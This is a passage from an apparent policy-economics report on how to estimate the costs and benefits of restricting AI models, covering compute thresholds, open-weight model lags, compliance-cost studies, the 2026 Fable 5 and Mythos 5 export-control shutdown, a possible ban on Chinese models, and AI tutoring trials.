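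Thresholds also become outdated. Cravath (2026), a law firm, explains that models can now do more with less computation because developers can train one model on the outputs of another (distillation) or use designs that activate only part of a model for each input. If developers needed a third as much computation each year for the same result, a capability that took 10^26 operations today would take about 1.1 × 10^25 in two years. A fixed threshold would then miss that capability but still cover bigger models that nobody considered dangerous any longer. LawAI expects both kinds of error and wants legislators to include a way to update the threshold. The analyst should also estimate the cost of those updates, since a rule that an agency can revise may cover very different companies in its third year.

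### The dispute over 10^25

Since June 2026 Anthropic has recommended a lower threshold, 10^25 operations, for models from large developers. The company used that threshold in a draft federal bill, which David Sacks, a venture capitalist and former White House AI adviser, attacked in October. 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns* (2026) quotes him as saying that the bill would "eventually sweep in most of Silicon Valley". On November 30 he argued that large laboratories could absorb the cost of compliance more easily than small ones, according to EconoTimes' *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs* (2026), which puts the leading models at about 10^27 operations, a hundred times the proposed threshold.

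Four days later, Anthropic's disclosure weakened the first half of that argument. If some models at the frontier used less than 10^26 operations, 10^25 is much closer to the frontier than Sacks supposed. His point about fixed costs still holds. A compliance program that costs $2 million a year takes 0.02 percent of the revenue of a company with $10 billion in sales and 10 percent of the revenue of one with $20 million. An estimate that reports only the total would omit this difference and any later harm to competition.

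Lawmakers can reduce the problem by adding a second condition. The investment firm a16z, which has a large stake in startups, argues for thresholds based on revenue. SB 53 already combines the two, reserving its heaviest duties for frontier developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. However, a small company that distills a dangerous capability from a larger model would escape those duties. Anthropic says the lower threshold would probably affect it more than most other developers, since it considers its training unusually efficient. That makes the proposal look less self-serving, though the added duties may matter little to a company that already has a large compliance staff.

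Pachocki's limits would be based partly on pretraining loss, which measures how well a model predicts text after the first stage of training. Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, finds loss useful for forecasting but notes that it does not reflect the second stage, reinforcement learning, in which models learn to write code and solve scientific problems. Two models with the same loss could therefore differ widely in the ability a government wants to restrict.

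Anthropic's draft bill also contained a definition based on harm. The government could block a model only if it threatened more than $1 billion in damage or more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, according to TechSpot's *Anthropic wants AI models blocked only if they threaten over $1 billion* (2026). This definition comes closest to what the government cares about, but its cost is the hardest to estimate in advance because nobody can count the models that would meet the test. Stanciuc's *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (2026) reports that safety advocates complained the definition would make a dangerous model harder to stop. The company promised changes, so an estimate based on the October draft would already need redoing.

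### The baseline

The baseline has to include what existing law requires. The EU AI Act's threshold is also 10^25 operations, so a large American developer that sells in Europe would already have done part of the work needed to comply with a US rule at the same threshold. The added cost for that company could be small. A developer that sells only in the US would pay the full cost, which gives some further support to Sacks's complaint.

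The baseline should include voluntary precautions. If a company would have limited a model to vetted users anyway, a law that requires the same thing adds little cost and prevents little harm. An analyst who leaves these precautions out will overstate the law's costs and benefits. But the company could drop them when a rival releases something similar, so assuming they are permanent will understate both.

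The largest uncertainty is usually what rivals will do. When a government restricts one developer, users can turn to another, and open-weight models are the most important substitute because nobody can withdraw them. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measures how many days open-weight models took to match earlier scores of the best closed models. On December 3, 2026, the Chinese model Kimi K3.1 Pro was 93 days behind and Amazon's Ergo was 177.

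The gap is wider in some fields. Barry, in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, an October 2026 analysis for the research group Epoch AI, found that the best open-weight model scored as well on cybersecurity as the best closed models had six to seven months earlier. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, based on tests by Britain's AI Security Institute, puts the lag at four to seven months, down from six to ten through most of 2025.

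The measured lag of open models also depends on the choice of test. *How far behind are open models?* compares results on 17 benchmarks and finds a lag of four to six months on those with public questions, but eight to ten months on those with private ones. One likely reason is that developers can train, deliberately or not, on public questions. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists lags of about three months on average in October 2025, four in May 2026, and seven on a test of visual reasoning about furniture assembly.

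| Estimate | What it compares | Lag of open-weight models |
|---|---|---|
| Raschka, December 2026 | Overall scores, Kimi K3.1 Pro | 93 days |
| Raschka, December 2026 | Overall scores, Amazon's Ergo | 177 days |
| Epoch AI, May 2026 | Average on a general index since January | 4 months |
| AISI | Cybersecurity | 4–7 months |
| Barry, October 2026 | Cybersecurity | 6–7 months |
| *How far behind are open models?* | Public benchmarks | 4–6 months |
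| *How far behind are open models?* | Private benchmarks | 8–10 months |

### From a lag to a delay

These figures allow a simple inference. If a restriction on one developer lasts T months and a substitute arrives after L months, the restriction delays the capability by whichever is shorter:

Delay = min(T, L)

A two-year ban on one company's model would thus delay a general capability by about three months and a cybersecurity capability by about six or seven. The analyst should count averted harms and forgone benefits only during the delay, although the developer may lose sales for the full two years.

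The inference assumes that no other closed developer releases the same capability sooner. Several companies compete at the frontier, so a rule aimed at one of them may delay the capability by only weeks. The inference also assumes that the government does not restrict the substitutes. A rule covering all developers in its jurisdiction could cause a longer delay, although it would not bind foreign developers.

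The lag also has to stay the same in future, but the AISI results suggest that it changes. The restriction may itself affect the lag. Developers of open-weight models can learn from a released model by distilling its outputs or by seeing what is possible. If the restricted model never reaches the public, they may need longer than the historical lag to catch up, and the restriction would then work better than the formula predicts. However, the published lags are measured from when a closed model appears. If a developer has already held its model back for months, its rivals have had that time to catch up before the restriction starts.

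Finally, models with equal scores have to be equally useful for the purpose at issue. Interconnects' *My bets on open models, mid-2026* (2026) predicts that open models will spread mainly in repetitive automation, while closed laboratories may pull ahead in areas where they can train on feedback from their own users. An open substitute that disappoints a business might still be adequate for a criminal. Hardware also matters. Epoch AI found in August 2025 that models small enough to run on a consumer's graphics card took up to a year to match the frontier.

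The table below applies these ideas to a hypothetical capability that would be worth $50 million a month to lawful users and cause $60 million a month in expected harm. The government restricts the only developer for a year. Compliance and enforcement cost $40 million, and each group switches completely once it has a substitute.

| Substitute arrives | Harms averted | Forgone benefits | Net benefit after $40m in costs |
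|---|---|---|---|
| Not within the year | $720m | $600m | $80m |
| After 6.5 months, for everyone | $390m | $325m | $25m |
| After 3 months, for everyone | $180m | $150m | −$10m |
| After 3 months for criminals, 6 for lawful users | $180m | $300m | −$160m |

The last row is plausible. A criminal could use Kimi after three months, but a company that will not use Chinese models would have to wait about six months for something like Ergo.

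Uren (2026) goes further. In *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot*, written in June during a dispute over access to Anthropic's Mythos model, he argues that governments can no longer confine powerful hacking abilities to well-meaning users. "Moot" seems too strong if open-weight models are half a year behind, because defenders can repair a lot of software in that time. For some tasks, though, no lag remains. Epoch AI reported in late October that the open-weight model GLM 5.3 had turned security fixes for the Firefox browser into working attacks before users received the updates, at about $1,000 each. Restricting a stronger model would not prevent such attacks, because the lag matters only for things that models already in circulation cannot do.

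Opponents of regulation use the same kind of figure. Fox Business' *Ex-White House ‘AI czar’ warns US could lose AI race to China* quotes Sacks as saying that the United States is "only six to nine months ahead of China". If so, an American restriction that lasted longer than that would cost American companies sales to Chinese competitors. But American users would not go without the capability for long, so an analyst who cites the short lead as evidence of lost sales cannot also use it to argue for a large loss to users.

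### What the European Commission counted

Once analysts have defined the restriction and the baseline, compliance cost is the easiest part of the analysis to estimate. They usually use the standard cost model, in which they divide a rule into tasks, estimate the hours and outside fees each task requires, and multiply by the number of products or companies affected.

The European Commission estimated compliance costs for its 2021 proposal for the AI Act, using an AI system costing €170,000 as the reference product. The act's "high-risk" category includes systems used in hiring, credit scoring and policing. The supplier of a high-risk system would spend an estimated €6,000 to €7,000 to bring it into line with the act, and another €3,000 to €7,500 to have the result verified. Users would spend an estimated €5,000 to €8,000 a year on human oversight where the system needed it.

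The supporting study, by the Centre for European Policy Studies (CEPS) and two consultancies, contained a much higher figure for the same system:

| Requirement | Cost per system |
|---|---|
| Robustness and accuracy | €10,733 |
| Human oversight | €7,764 |
| Documentation and record-keeping | €4,390 |
| Information for users | €3,627 |
| Training data | €2,763 |
| **Total** | **€29,277** |

The total is 17 percent of €170,000. It applies to a company that does none of these things already, whereas the Commission assumed that a competent developer would test its product's accuracy with or without a law. The gap between €7,000 and €29,277 comes largely from this difference in baseline and the Commission's decision to count oversight as a cost to users.

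In July 2021 Benjamin Mueller of the Center for Data Innovation, a think tank critical of the proposed EU AI Act, estimated that the act would cost the European economy €31 billion over five years and reduce investment in AI by almost 20 percent. Researchers from CEPS replied convincingly that he had misread their study. Its estimate of a 17 percent added cost was a maximum and applied only to high-risk systems, which the Commission expected to make up 5 to 15 percent of all AI systems. If a tenth of AI spending goes to high-risk systems, a 17 percent added cost for them raises overall spending by 1.7 percent.

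Mueller's other figure is better supported. He warned that a small company with a turnover of €10 million could spend up to €400,000 to put one high-risk system on the market. That is close to the CEPS study's highest estimate for setting up a quality management system (€330,000) plus a year's upkeep (€71,400). A maker of medical devices must have such a system anyway and would pay far less. A software startup might not have one, and its costs could then be far higher than the €6,000 to €7,000 in the Commission's summary.

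The Commission's total depended heavily on how many systems would be high-risk, and companies could not easily tell which ones were. In 2023 the German initiative appliedAI classified 106 AI systems under the draft act. It judged 18 percent to be high-risk and 42 percent low-risk, and could not decide about the other 40 percent. At the same cost per system, the total would be almost twice as large with a high-risk share of 18 percent as with one of 10 percent. If every unclear case were high-risk, the share would be 58 percent and the total nearly six times as large. The final text of 2024 changed which systems count as high-risk by exempting some listed systems that do not materially influence a decision. It also added the duties on general-purpose models.

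The Commission's compliance figures also exclude the practices that the act prohibits, such as certain kinds of social scoring. They cover only the cost of selling a permitted system, so they do not help an analyst estimate the cost of a ban.

### Prohibited products in a compliance model

The UK government faced the same difficulty in 2023, when it commissioned the consultancy Frontier Economics to model the costs of different ways of regulating AI. A prohibited product has no compliance program, so moving a product from "high-risk" to "prohibited" would remove its testing and paperwork costs from the total and add nothing in their place, unless the modeler included a separate line for the prohibited product.

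The developer's loss should be measured as lost profit instead of lost revenue, as in CBO's mandate test. If a developer would have sold £1 million of a banned product and spent £700,000 making and supporting it, the ban costs the developer £300,000. Even that may be too high after the first year or two, because the engineers will work on something else. Using the full £1 million would treat their wages as a loss to society, although another employer could use their skills. Neither figure includes the loss to users, which the next section explains how to value.

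British analysts also could not use the European unit costs without adjusting them. The government's 2023 white paper proposed that existing regulators apply a set of general principles, at first without a new statute, so what companies would have to do depended on guidance the regulators had not yet written.

### California's estimate and its revision

California's assessment of its proposed rules on automated decisions shows how much a rule's scope affects its cost. The California Privacy Protection Agency proposed a package that covered automated decision-making technology, risk assessments, cybersecurity audits and changes to existing privacy rules. In its 2024 standardized assessment, the agency estimated that about 52,000 businesses were subject to the state's privacy law and that the package would cost businesses about $3.5 billion in the first year.

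Most of the $3.5 billion that both sides quoted as the cost of regulating AI had little to do with AI. Cybersecurity audits accounted for about $2 billion, the rules on automated decisions for about $835 million and the risk assessments for roughly $200 million. The agency had estimated the hours that lawyers, engineers and managers would need for each duty, then multiplied them by wages and by the number of businesses it expected the rules to affect.

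In May 2025, after companies and the governor objected, the agency narrowed the rules. It limited the definition of automated decision-making technology to systems that replace or substantially replace human judgment, and it dropped duties related to behavioral advertising. Its staff then estimated that the first-year cost of the automated-decision rules would fall to $143 million, and that about 90 percent of the businesses originally covered by those rules would no longer have to comply. The estimate for the whole package fell to about $1.2 billion.

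The estimated cost of the automated-decision rules fell by 83 percent because the revision covered fewer systems, not because of new information about the technology or legal fees. The revision must have reduced the benefits too, since people affected by the excluded systems lost the right to a notice or an opt-out. Comparing the revised cost of $143 million with benefits calculated for the original draft would therefore mix two different rules. The estimate also omits the value lost when a business gives up a useful system to avoid the paperwork. For a company deciding whether to adopt a new tool, that loss could be larger than the cost of compliance.

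### Asking language models

Will Rinehart of the American Enterprise Institute (AEI), a think tank generally skeptical of regulation, tried a cheaper method in 2025. He used several leading language models to estimate, from the text of AI legislation, what a company would spend to comply, and compared the estimates with official figures where available.

The method takes hours instead of months, anyone can repeat it with a different bill or assumed company, and it requires the analyst to list the tasks that a law creates. A spread of answers across models may also show which clauses are ambiguous. But agreement among the models is weak evidence that they are right. They were trained on much of the same text, including official assessments and the lobbying material written against them, so their errors are likely to be similar. They also lack access to a company's own records of staff time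 and existing practice, which matter most. The output is probably best used as a checklist of costs that an official estimate may have omitted, with a human analyst supplying the hours and wages.

### Bans on image generators

Two recent prohibitions come closer to banning a capability than any of the rules above. The UK's Crime and Policing Bill, which ministers introduced in February 2025, created an offence of making, possessing or supplying an AI tool designed to produce child sexual abuse images. The European Union's ban on "nudification" apps, which generate sexual images of real people without their consent, began to apply in December 2026, according to the European Commission.

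A UK department that proposes a new offence has to estimate the extra work for courts, prisons and probation. For the image-generator offence, this estimate covers the cost of punishing people who break the law. It leaves out the value of their lost use of the tool, following the usual convention that gains from serious crime do not count as benefits. Few people would object in this case, but the convention would be much harder to defend for a general capability that criminals and honest users share.

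Lawful developers bear some costs. They have to make sure nobody could treat their models as illegal tools. Until ministers acted, they also risked prosecution if they tested whether a model would produce such images. In November 2025 the government proposed letting authorized testers do this. The change probably lowered the cost of the law and raised its benefit, since developers can fix a fault more easily once they have found it. There appears to be no published estimate of either effect.

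The European ban became law as an amendment that the Parliament and the Council added while negotiating the Commission's November 2025 proposal to amend the AI Act. The staff analysis that accompanied the proposal therefore did not cover it. The Parliament and the Council assess the impact of their own amendments only when they consider it necessary, and they do not appear to have published a cost estimate for the ban. Few people would count the lost profits of the apps' sellers, so a useful estimate would have focused on developers of ordinary image models. They would bear most of the cost, because they have to filter requests and will sometimes refuse legitimate ones from artists or doctors.

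## Estimating the benefits a restriction would delay or prevent

A filter that refuses a doctor's legitimate request may harm the doctor considerably but has little effect on the developer. Losses like the doctor's are especially hard to estimate before anyone has bought the product.

To value such a product, an analyst needs to forecast its sales at a likely price and estimate how many buyers would be lost if the price rose. The forecast can come from sales of a similar product, a paid pilot, or surveys that ask people to choose between the product and money. All of these can be very wrong for a new kind of product. Around 1980, the consultancy McKinsey told AT&T to expect about 900,000 American mobile phone subscribers in 2000, but the actual number was over 100 million.

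### From revenue to consumer surplus

Economists often turn a sales forecast into consumer surplus by assuming that demand is a straight line. At price P people buy Q units, and at some higher price P* the last buyer gives up. The surplus is the triangle between the demand line and the price people pay:

Surplus = ½ × (P* − P) × Q

The price elasticity of demand, e, is the percentage by which sales fall when the price rises by 1 percent. On a straight line, sales fall from Q to zero as the price climbs from P to P*, so each extra dollar loses Q / (P* − P) units. The elasticity at the current price is therefore:

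e = (P / Q) × Q / (P* − P) = P / (P* − P)

It follows that P* − P equals P / e. Put that into the first formula, write R for yearly revenue (P × Q), and the result is:

Surplus = R / (2e)

Consumer surplus is half of revenue divided by the elasticity. If an AI product would earn $10 billion a year and the elasticity is 0.5, its users would gain $10 billion a year beyond what they pay. A 90-day delay would cost them about a quarter of that, or $2.5 billion. If substitutes supply 80 percent of the value in the meantime, the loss falls to $0.5 billion.

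| Elasticity | Surplus per year | Lost in 90 days | Lost if substitutes supply 80% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | $20bn | $4.9bn | $1.0bn |
| 0.5 | $10bn | $2.5bn | $0.5bn |
| 1 | $5bn | $1.2bn | $0.2bn |
| 2 | $2.5bn | $0.6bn | $0.1bn |

The elasticity matters as much as the revenue, and analysts usually know less about it. A value of 0.5 is a strong assumption. At that elasticity, a company could raise its price by 1 percent, lose only half a percent of its sales and earn more. A company maximizing its current profit would keep raising its price until the elasticity exceeded 1, where surplus is less than half of revenue. AI developers trying to win customers may well keep their prices below that point, but an analyst who assumes 0.5 should explain why the developer would forgo the extra profit.

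Data from existing AI models don't settle how usage would change if one model's price rose and its quality stayed the same. *State of AI* (2026) analyzed 100 trillion tokens (small units of text) of traffic on OpenRouter, a marketplace where developers can reach many competing models, and found that a 10 percent lower price was associated with only 0.5 to 0.7 percent more usage. If that were treated as an elasticity of about 0.06, the surplus on $10 billion of revenue would be more than $80 billion. But the study compares different models, and the expensive ones are generally better, so its figure doesn't isolate the effect of price.

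An analyst who applies the 80 percent deduction for substitutes can easily count the same substitutes twice. If the elasticity comes from a market where people could already buy alternatives, the demand curve reflects those alternatives, and the surplus is only the value the product adds beyond them. The deduction then applies only to substitutes missing from the data, such as a rival model released during the delay.

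The formula doesn't work for free products because they have no revenue. In 2025 the economists Avinash Collis and Erik Brynjolfsson instead asked Americans how much they would have to be paid to give up generative AI for a month, and estimated a surplus of $97 billion for 2024, against revenue of about $7 billion. The formula would need an elasticity of about 0.04 to produce the same answer. People tend to ask for more to give a thing up than they would pay to get it, so $97 billion may be too high, but an estimate from revenue alone would have missed most of the value to people who paid nothing. The survey worked because respondents had used the product, whereas before launch they would be guessing.

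### Profit, spillovers and the length of the loss

A delay also reduces producers' profits. If the developer would keep a fifth of its $10 billion in annual revenue as profit, a 90-day delay would cost it about $0.5 billion. Society loses less than that when customers move to rivals, because the rivals earn profit from them.

Spillovers are gains to people who neither buy nor sell the product. When a company uses an AI model to repair widely used software, everyone who runs that software is safer. William Nordhaus estimated in 2004 that innovators in the American economy had captured only about 2 percent of the total value of their innovations, and that most of the rest went to consumers. His figure is an average over half a century and includes the effects of cheap imitations that appeared years later, so an analyst can't calculate one product's social value by multiplying its profit by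 fifty. Still, the estimate suggests that forecast company profits are a poor measure of the benefits lost to a ban.

How long the loss lasts can matter more than any of these. Suppose the benefits of a new tool grow steadily from nothing to $10 billion a year over five years and then level off. If a 90-day delay only postpones the start, and users then catch up to where they would have been, the loss is the first 90 days of benefits, about $60 million. If the delay pushes back the whole path of adoption, every later stage arrives 90 days late, and the undiscounted loss is $2.5 billion. Which estimate is closer depends on what slows adoption. Firms that need years to retrain staff and rebuild their systems can't start until they have the tool, so a later launch delays most of their progress.

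A permanent loss is larger still. At a 7 percent discount rate, $10 billion a year forever is worth $143 billion today. A 10 percent chance that a short delay leads the developer to abandon the product, and that nobody else supplies it, therefore adds about $14 billion to the expected cost, several times the cost of the delay. Even a short delay can also cause permanent losses for some people, such as patients who die before a drug arrives.

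### Three attempts to price a delay

Jerry Hausman's 1997 study of new telephone services is the best-known use of this approach. Regulators and then a court decree kept America's local telephone companies from offering voice mail for most of the 1980s. Hausman estimated demand from sales after the service began and found that consumers gained about $1.3 billion a year from it by 1994, roughly what each year of delay had cost them. He put the gain from cellular telephones, which the Federal Communications Commission took more than a decade to license, at tens of billions of dollars a year.

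The demand estimates have the advantage of being based on actual purchases, but the baseline is less reliable. It assumes that American cellular service could have started up to ten years before its 1983 launch. Japan launched a commercial network in 1979 and the Nordic countries did in 1981, which is evidence that the United States was two to four years late, although regulators may have delayed those launches too. A network in 1973 would also have offered a much worse product. Even in 1983, the first handheld cellular phone on the American market cost almost $4,000, so multiplying the value of a 1994 service by ten years of delay would overstate the loss.

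Sam Peltzman's 1973 study examined a 1962 law that required drug companies to prove a new drug worked before selling it. The number of new drugs fell from over 40 a year to about 16. Peltzman fitted a statistical model to the years before the law, used it to predict how many drugs would otherwise have appeared, and valued the missing ones with a demand curve. He then subtracted the money patients saved by no longer buying useless drugs, which he judged to be a small amount because doctors soon stopped prescribing such drugs. He estimated that the net loss to consumers was equivalent to a 5 to 10 percent tax on their drug purchases.

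Later work suggests that both of his main assumptions were too strong. Henry Grabowski, John Vernon and Lacy Glenn Thomas compared the United States with Britain, which didn't then have the same requirement. Research productivity fell about sixfold in the United States during the 1960s, but it also fell about threefold in Britain, so the law can't explain the whole decline. The evidence against his other assumption, that doctors had already weeded out the useless drugs, is stronger. When the Food and Drug Administration reviewed medicines it had approved between 1938 and 1962, it found 1,051 of 3,443 products ineffective.

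Peltzman's broader point that delaying drugs harms patients has held up better, at least for drugs that companies had already tested. In 2008 Tomas Philipson and colleagues studied the faster drug reviews that followed a 1992 law. They estimated that earlier access saved 140,000 to 310,000 years of life, and that unsafe drugs approved in the same period caused the loss of at most 56,000.

In 2017, Nidhi Kalra and David Groves of RAND, a research organization, estimated how waiting for safer automated vehicles would affect road deaths. Their model compared releasing the vehicles in 2020, when they were 10 percent safer than the average human driver, with waiting until they were 75 or 90 percent safer. Early release saved more lives in nearly all of the futures they simulated, in some cases hundreds of thousands more over several decades. This was mainly because the vehicles improved as they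 drove, so releasing them early also made very safe vehicles available sooner.

The result depends on the public continuing to accept the vehicles after they kill people. In October 2023 a robotaxi run by Cruise, a General Motors subsidiary, dragged a pedestrian along a San Francisco street. California suspended Cruise's permits within weeks, and General Motors stopped funding the business a year later. Waymo, the market leader, expanded slowly, and its researchers reported in 2025 that its vehicles had 85 percent fewer crashes with serious injuries than human drivers over 56.7 million miles. Waymo was evaluating its own product, in cities it chose. If the figure is right, Waymo ended up closer to RAND's cautious option than to its early one, mostly because the engineering was hard. So nobody has yet tested whether cars that are barely safer than people would have improved as fast as the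 model assumed.

Hausman and Peltzman could observe a market after the restriction took effect, but RAND had to assume both the quality of the product and how quickly people would adopt it. Estimates for a new AI capability usually require the same assumptions.

### Eighteen days without Fable 5

On June 12, 2026, shortly after the release of two frontier models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, the US Commerce Department sent Anthropic a letter requiring a license before any foreign person could have access to either one. According to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), this covered foreigners anywhere in the world, including Anthropic's own foreign employees in the United States. The letter reportedly followed a warning that researchers had found a way around the models' safeguards that would have let users find unknown software flaws and write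 code to exploit them. Anthropic said it couldn't block only foreigners at short notice, and disabled both models for everyone.

The letter prohibited foreign access to the models, but the easiest way to comply was a global shutdown, so American users lost them as well. Official American analyses concentrate on costs to people in the United States, so an analyst who had read only the letter would probably have counted little beyond the developer's lost sales and missed the loss to American users.

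*Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026) reports that the government let Anthropic restore Mythos 5 to more than 100 American companies and federal agencies on June 26, then lifted the restrictions on both models on June 30. Fable 5 returned to the public the next day. *The US government's latest U-turn on Anthropic's Mythos sends mixed signals* (Chatham House, 2026) recounts that the European Union had received an offer of access to Mythos in early June, after weeks of negotiation, and lost it within days.

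Jeffrey Kessler, the Commerce official in charge of export controls, told a House committee that there had been no interagency review of the letter and that the law didn't require one, according to S&P Global (2026). The State, Defense and Energy departments review applications for export licenses, but a letter of this kind doesn't need their formal agreement. Kessler said the decision rested on the government's own evaluation of the risks, and pointed to the department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) as the body that makes such assessments. A full appraisal would also estimate what users would lose, but the department doesn't appear to have published any such estimate.

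No one seems to have measured the loss since then either, but the formula gives a rough scale. At an elasticity of 0.5, an 18-day shutdown costs users about $49 million for each $1 billion a year that the two models would have earned. If other models supplied 80 percent of the value, the loss is about $10 million. Anthropic's older models and its competitors' models were still available, so the lower figure is probably more accurate for ordinary work. It would be too low for security teams that were using Mythos to repair software, because an unrepaired flaw endangers people who aren't customers.

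Press reports focused on customers who switched to Chinese models. KrASIA's *Chinese AI usage by US firms soared after Mythos restrictions* used data from OpenRouter, where traffic to Chinese models reached 25 trillion tokens in the last week of June. That was more than double the traffic at the end of May and 78 percent more than American models received. The figures appear to cover all of OpenRouter's users, although the headline is about American firms.

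Much of the rise had other causes. American companies on OpenRouter had sent more than 30 percent of their tokens to Chinese models in every week since February 8, compared with 4.5 percent in the first half of 2025, according to Quartz (2026). Fortune (2026) reported that the four most-used models on the platform were already Chinese in the week before June 16. The Chinese company Z.ai released GLM-5.2, a strong and cheap coding model, the day after the Commerce letter. *Will the New Export Controls Shake the Foundations* (Graylin and Rosenwasser, 2026) treats that release as a response to the controls. The controls may have influenced its timing and marketing, but Z.ai could not have trained the model in a day, and GLM-5.2 would have attracted users in June anyway.

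To separate these effects, a researcher would have to compare customers who had relied on Fable 5 with similar customers who hadn't, before and after June 12. Token counts alone aren't enough, because someone who moved to another American model would add nothing to the Chinese total, and a cheap model may use more tokens for the same job.

Graylin and Rosenwasser's main complaint is that a foreign business that has seen a model withdrawn overnight will trust the next one less and pay less to depend on it, even though the controls lasted less than three weeks. This cost is plausible and could exceed all the others, but so far the evidence for it is mostly competitors' advertising. A group of senators similarly warned in a letter that inconsistent policy would push customers toward Chinese suppliers. Sam Bresnick of Georgetown University told Fortune (2026) that the premium American companies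 charge was a bigger reason for customers to switch. The OpenRouter data fit his explanation better, since the shift began months before the controls.

### The $12 billion estimate

By late July the administration was considering restrictions on the Chinese models themselves, and an estimate soon circulated that a ban would cost American companies up to $12 billion a year. Sputnik Brasil's *EUA avaliam banir modelos chineses de IA aberta* (2026), from a Russian state outlet, took the figure from the South China Morning Post, which got it from Daniel Yue, a professor at Georgia Tech. Yue had calculated that OpenRouter's users would pay about $2 billion a year more without Chinese models. He extended this to the whole American economy and got a range of $3 billion to $12 billion, depending on how heavily the country relies on the models. He called the figures approximations because use outside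 central platforms is hard to trace.

The $2 billion figure is the right order of magnitude. If traffic to Chinese models stayed at 25 trillion tokens a week, it would total 1,300 trillion a year, and $2 billion would imply an average price gap of about $1.50 per million tokens. Chinese open models cost much less than closed ones. *Market Beliefs about Open vs. Closed AI* (2025) cites research estimating that open-weight models cost 70 to 90 percent less than equally capable closed models. But many of OpenRouter's users live outside the United States, where an American ban might not reach them.

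The step from $2 billion to $12 billion is weaker because it requires the extra cost of replacing Chinese AI to be six times as high for American companies as for everyone on OpenRouter. OpenRouter is also an unusual sample because its customers are mostly developers who want to switch between models, and *Demand for LLMs* (2025) notes that a few models and a few apps dominate its traffic. Nolan (2026) reports in *Chinese open-source AI is starting to win over U.S. businesses* that, in spending data from the payments company Ramp, 6.1 percent of businesses that buy AI paid for a platform that serves such models in July, up from 4.5 percent in January. These figures suggest fast growth from a small base, but they exclude companies that download a model and run it themselves, which Yue couldn't count either.

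American Action Forum's *Rethinking the Open-source AI Debate* cites a study which found that closed models cost six times as much as open ones and that switching could have saved users $24.8 billion in 2025. That figure isn't independent support for the estimate, because Yue wrote the study with Frank Nagle. It also covers something different, the savings from using more open models from any country.

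Yue's calculation holds use constant, but real users would adjust. Polsia's founder, Ben Cera, said that switching to Chinese open models had cut the startup's monthly AI bill from $1.2 million to $100,000. A ban would cost Polsia at most the difference of $1.1 million a month, and less if it dropped its least valuable work rather than pay more for it. If demand were linear and Polsia halved its use, it would lose three quarters of that amount, about $825,000 a month. The price gap is also shrinking, since the Chinese company Moonshot priced its Kimi K3 model close to mid-range American ones. American open-weight models, such as Amazon's Ergo, which appeared in December, also give users a cheaper alternative.

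The estimate is also a cost to users, and part of what they lose would go to American AI developers as profit. In an invented example, users spend $2 billion on Chinese models, the same work on American models costs them $14 billion, and it costs the American developers $8 billion to provide:

| Who | Change per year |
|---|---|
| American users | −$12bn |
| American developers' profit | +$6bn |
| **United States as a whole** | **−$6bn** |

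The startups that would pay have little reason to care about the last line. *Startups urge Trump not to ban Chinese open-weight AI* (Constantin, 2026) reports that nearly 200 of them, along with the investor Y Combinator, warned that a ban would kill hundreds of companies and hand the market to Anthropic. They have a stake in the decision, and a failed company's staff and customers go elsewhere. Their point about competition deserves more weight than their point about failures. If American developers raised their prices once the cheap Chinese models were gone, every customer would pay more, including those who had never used one. Yue's method leaves out that cost.

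If half of the users' cost came back as profit, as in the example, the $3 billion to $12 billion would fall to a net cost of $1.5 billion to $6 billion a year. A ban would have to avert at least that much harm to be worthwhile. According to Fortune (2026), the administration aimed to prevent a crippling cyberattack and keep the American lead in AI. Some of the evidence for the first aim concerns harms that a ban on business use would barely reduce, because criminals could still download the models. CNAS's *Test, Standardize, Restrict* (2026) describes tests in which one DeepSeek model complied with every request from CAISI for help with hacking and online scams, while comparable American models refused nearly all of them.

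CAISI also found security vulnerabilities in the models themselves, which put the businesses that run them at risk. A ban would remove that risk. A government laboratory has published five reports on the subject, so Brookings' *Why open-weight models are crucial for American AI leadership* (2026) is too dismissive when it objects that supporters of restrictions cite threats with "little to no supporting evidence". But the reports don't estimate the expected yearly loss to an American company that uses such a model.

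The House Homeland Security Committee (2026) argues instead from the cost of acting late. Small American carriers kept buying cheap network equipment from the Chinese companies Huawei and ZTE after a congressional warning in 2012, and Congress later had to fund a program of about $5 billion to remove it. If a ban on Chinese AI models today would avoid a similar bill, users would have paid more than $5 billion for the ban within five months at Yue's upper figure, or within 20 months at his lower one. The comparison with network equipment is also imperfect, because a developer on OpenRouter can change models in minutes, while engineers had to climb towers to replace Huawei's radios. It is closer for a company that has built its products around a modified Chinese model.

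This makes the narrower options look better than a general ban. Barring the models from federal contract work and sensitive infrastructure would give up only a small part of the savings and cover the users for whom a hidden flaw would do the most damage. CNAS, which takes the security threat seriously, also opposes a full ban.

### What test scores leave out

Yue could start from prices and usage, but before deployment an analyst mostly has test scores and has to allow for the evaluation gap. Three randomized trials of AI tutors, reported in 2026, show how wide that gap can be. All three used systems that could explain school or college work competently.

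| Trial | Setting | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Google DeepMind, June 2026 | Eight weeks of teacher-led use in Sierra Leone | Math scores up 0.26 standard deviations |
| Oreopoulos and Low, August 2026 | Khan Academy with an AI tutor in 18 Tennessee middle schools | Small gains, similar to those without the tutor |
| Liu and colleagues, October 2026 | Courses of 30 instructors at a US university | Final grades down 0.37 standard deviations |

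A standard deviation measures how widely students' results are spread. Google DeepMind equates its gain with more than a year of typical progress. An analyst shouldn't average the three results, because the students differ in age and country and the trials compared the tutor with different alternatives. The outcomes differ too. One is a math test and another is a course grade, and a standard deviation on the test isn't worth the same as a standard deviation in the grade.

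Differences in how people used the models probably matter more than any difference between the models themselves. Teachers ran the sessions in Sierra Leone, while students in Tennessee seldom opened the tutor, and a capability that people don't use has no benefit even if the model scores well. Liu and colleagues' result is harder to explain. Students may have let the tutor do work they would otherwise have learned from, in which case a more capable model could make the result worse.

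The Tennessee trial gives a government considering a ban on AI tutors the closest measure of the benefit it would forgo, because the trial compared the tutor with the software that schools would still have. That benefit was close to zero. In Sierra Leone, a ban would have deprived students of a substantial gain, and the strongest students would have lost the most. In the university courses, a ban would have raised grades.

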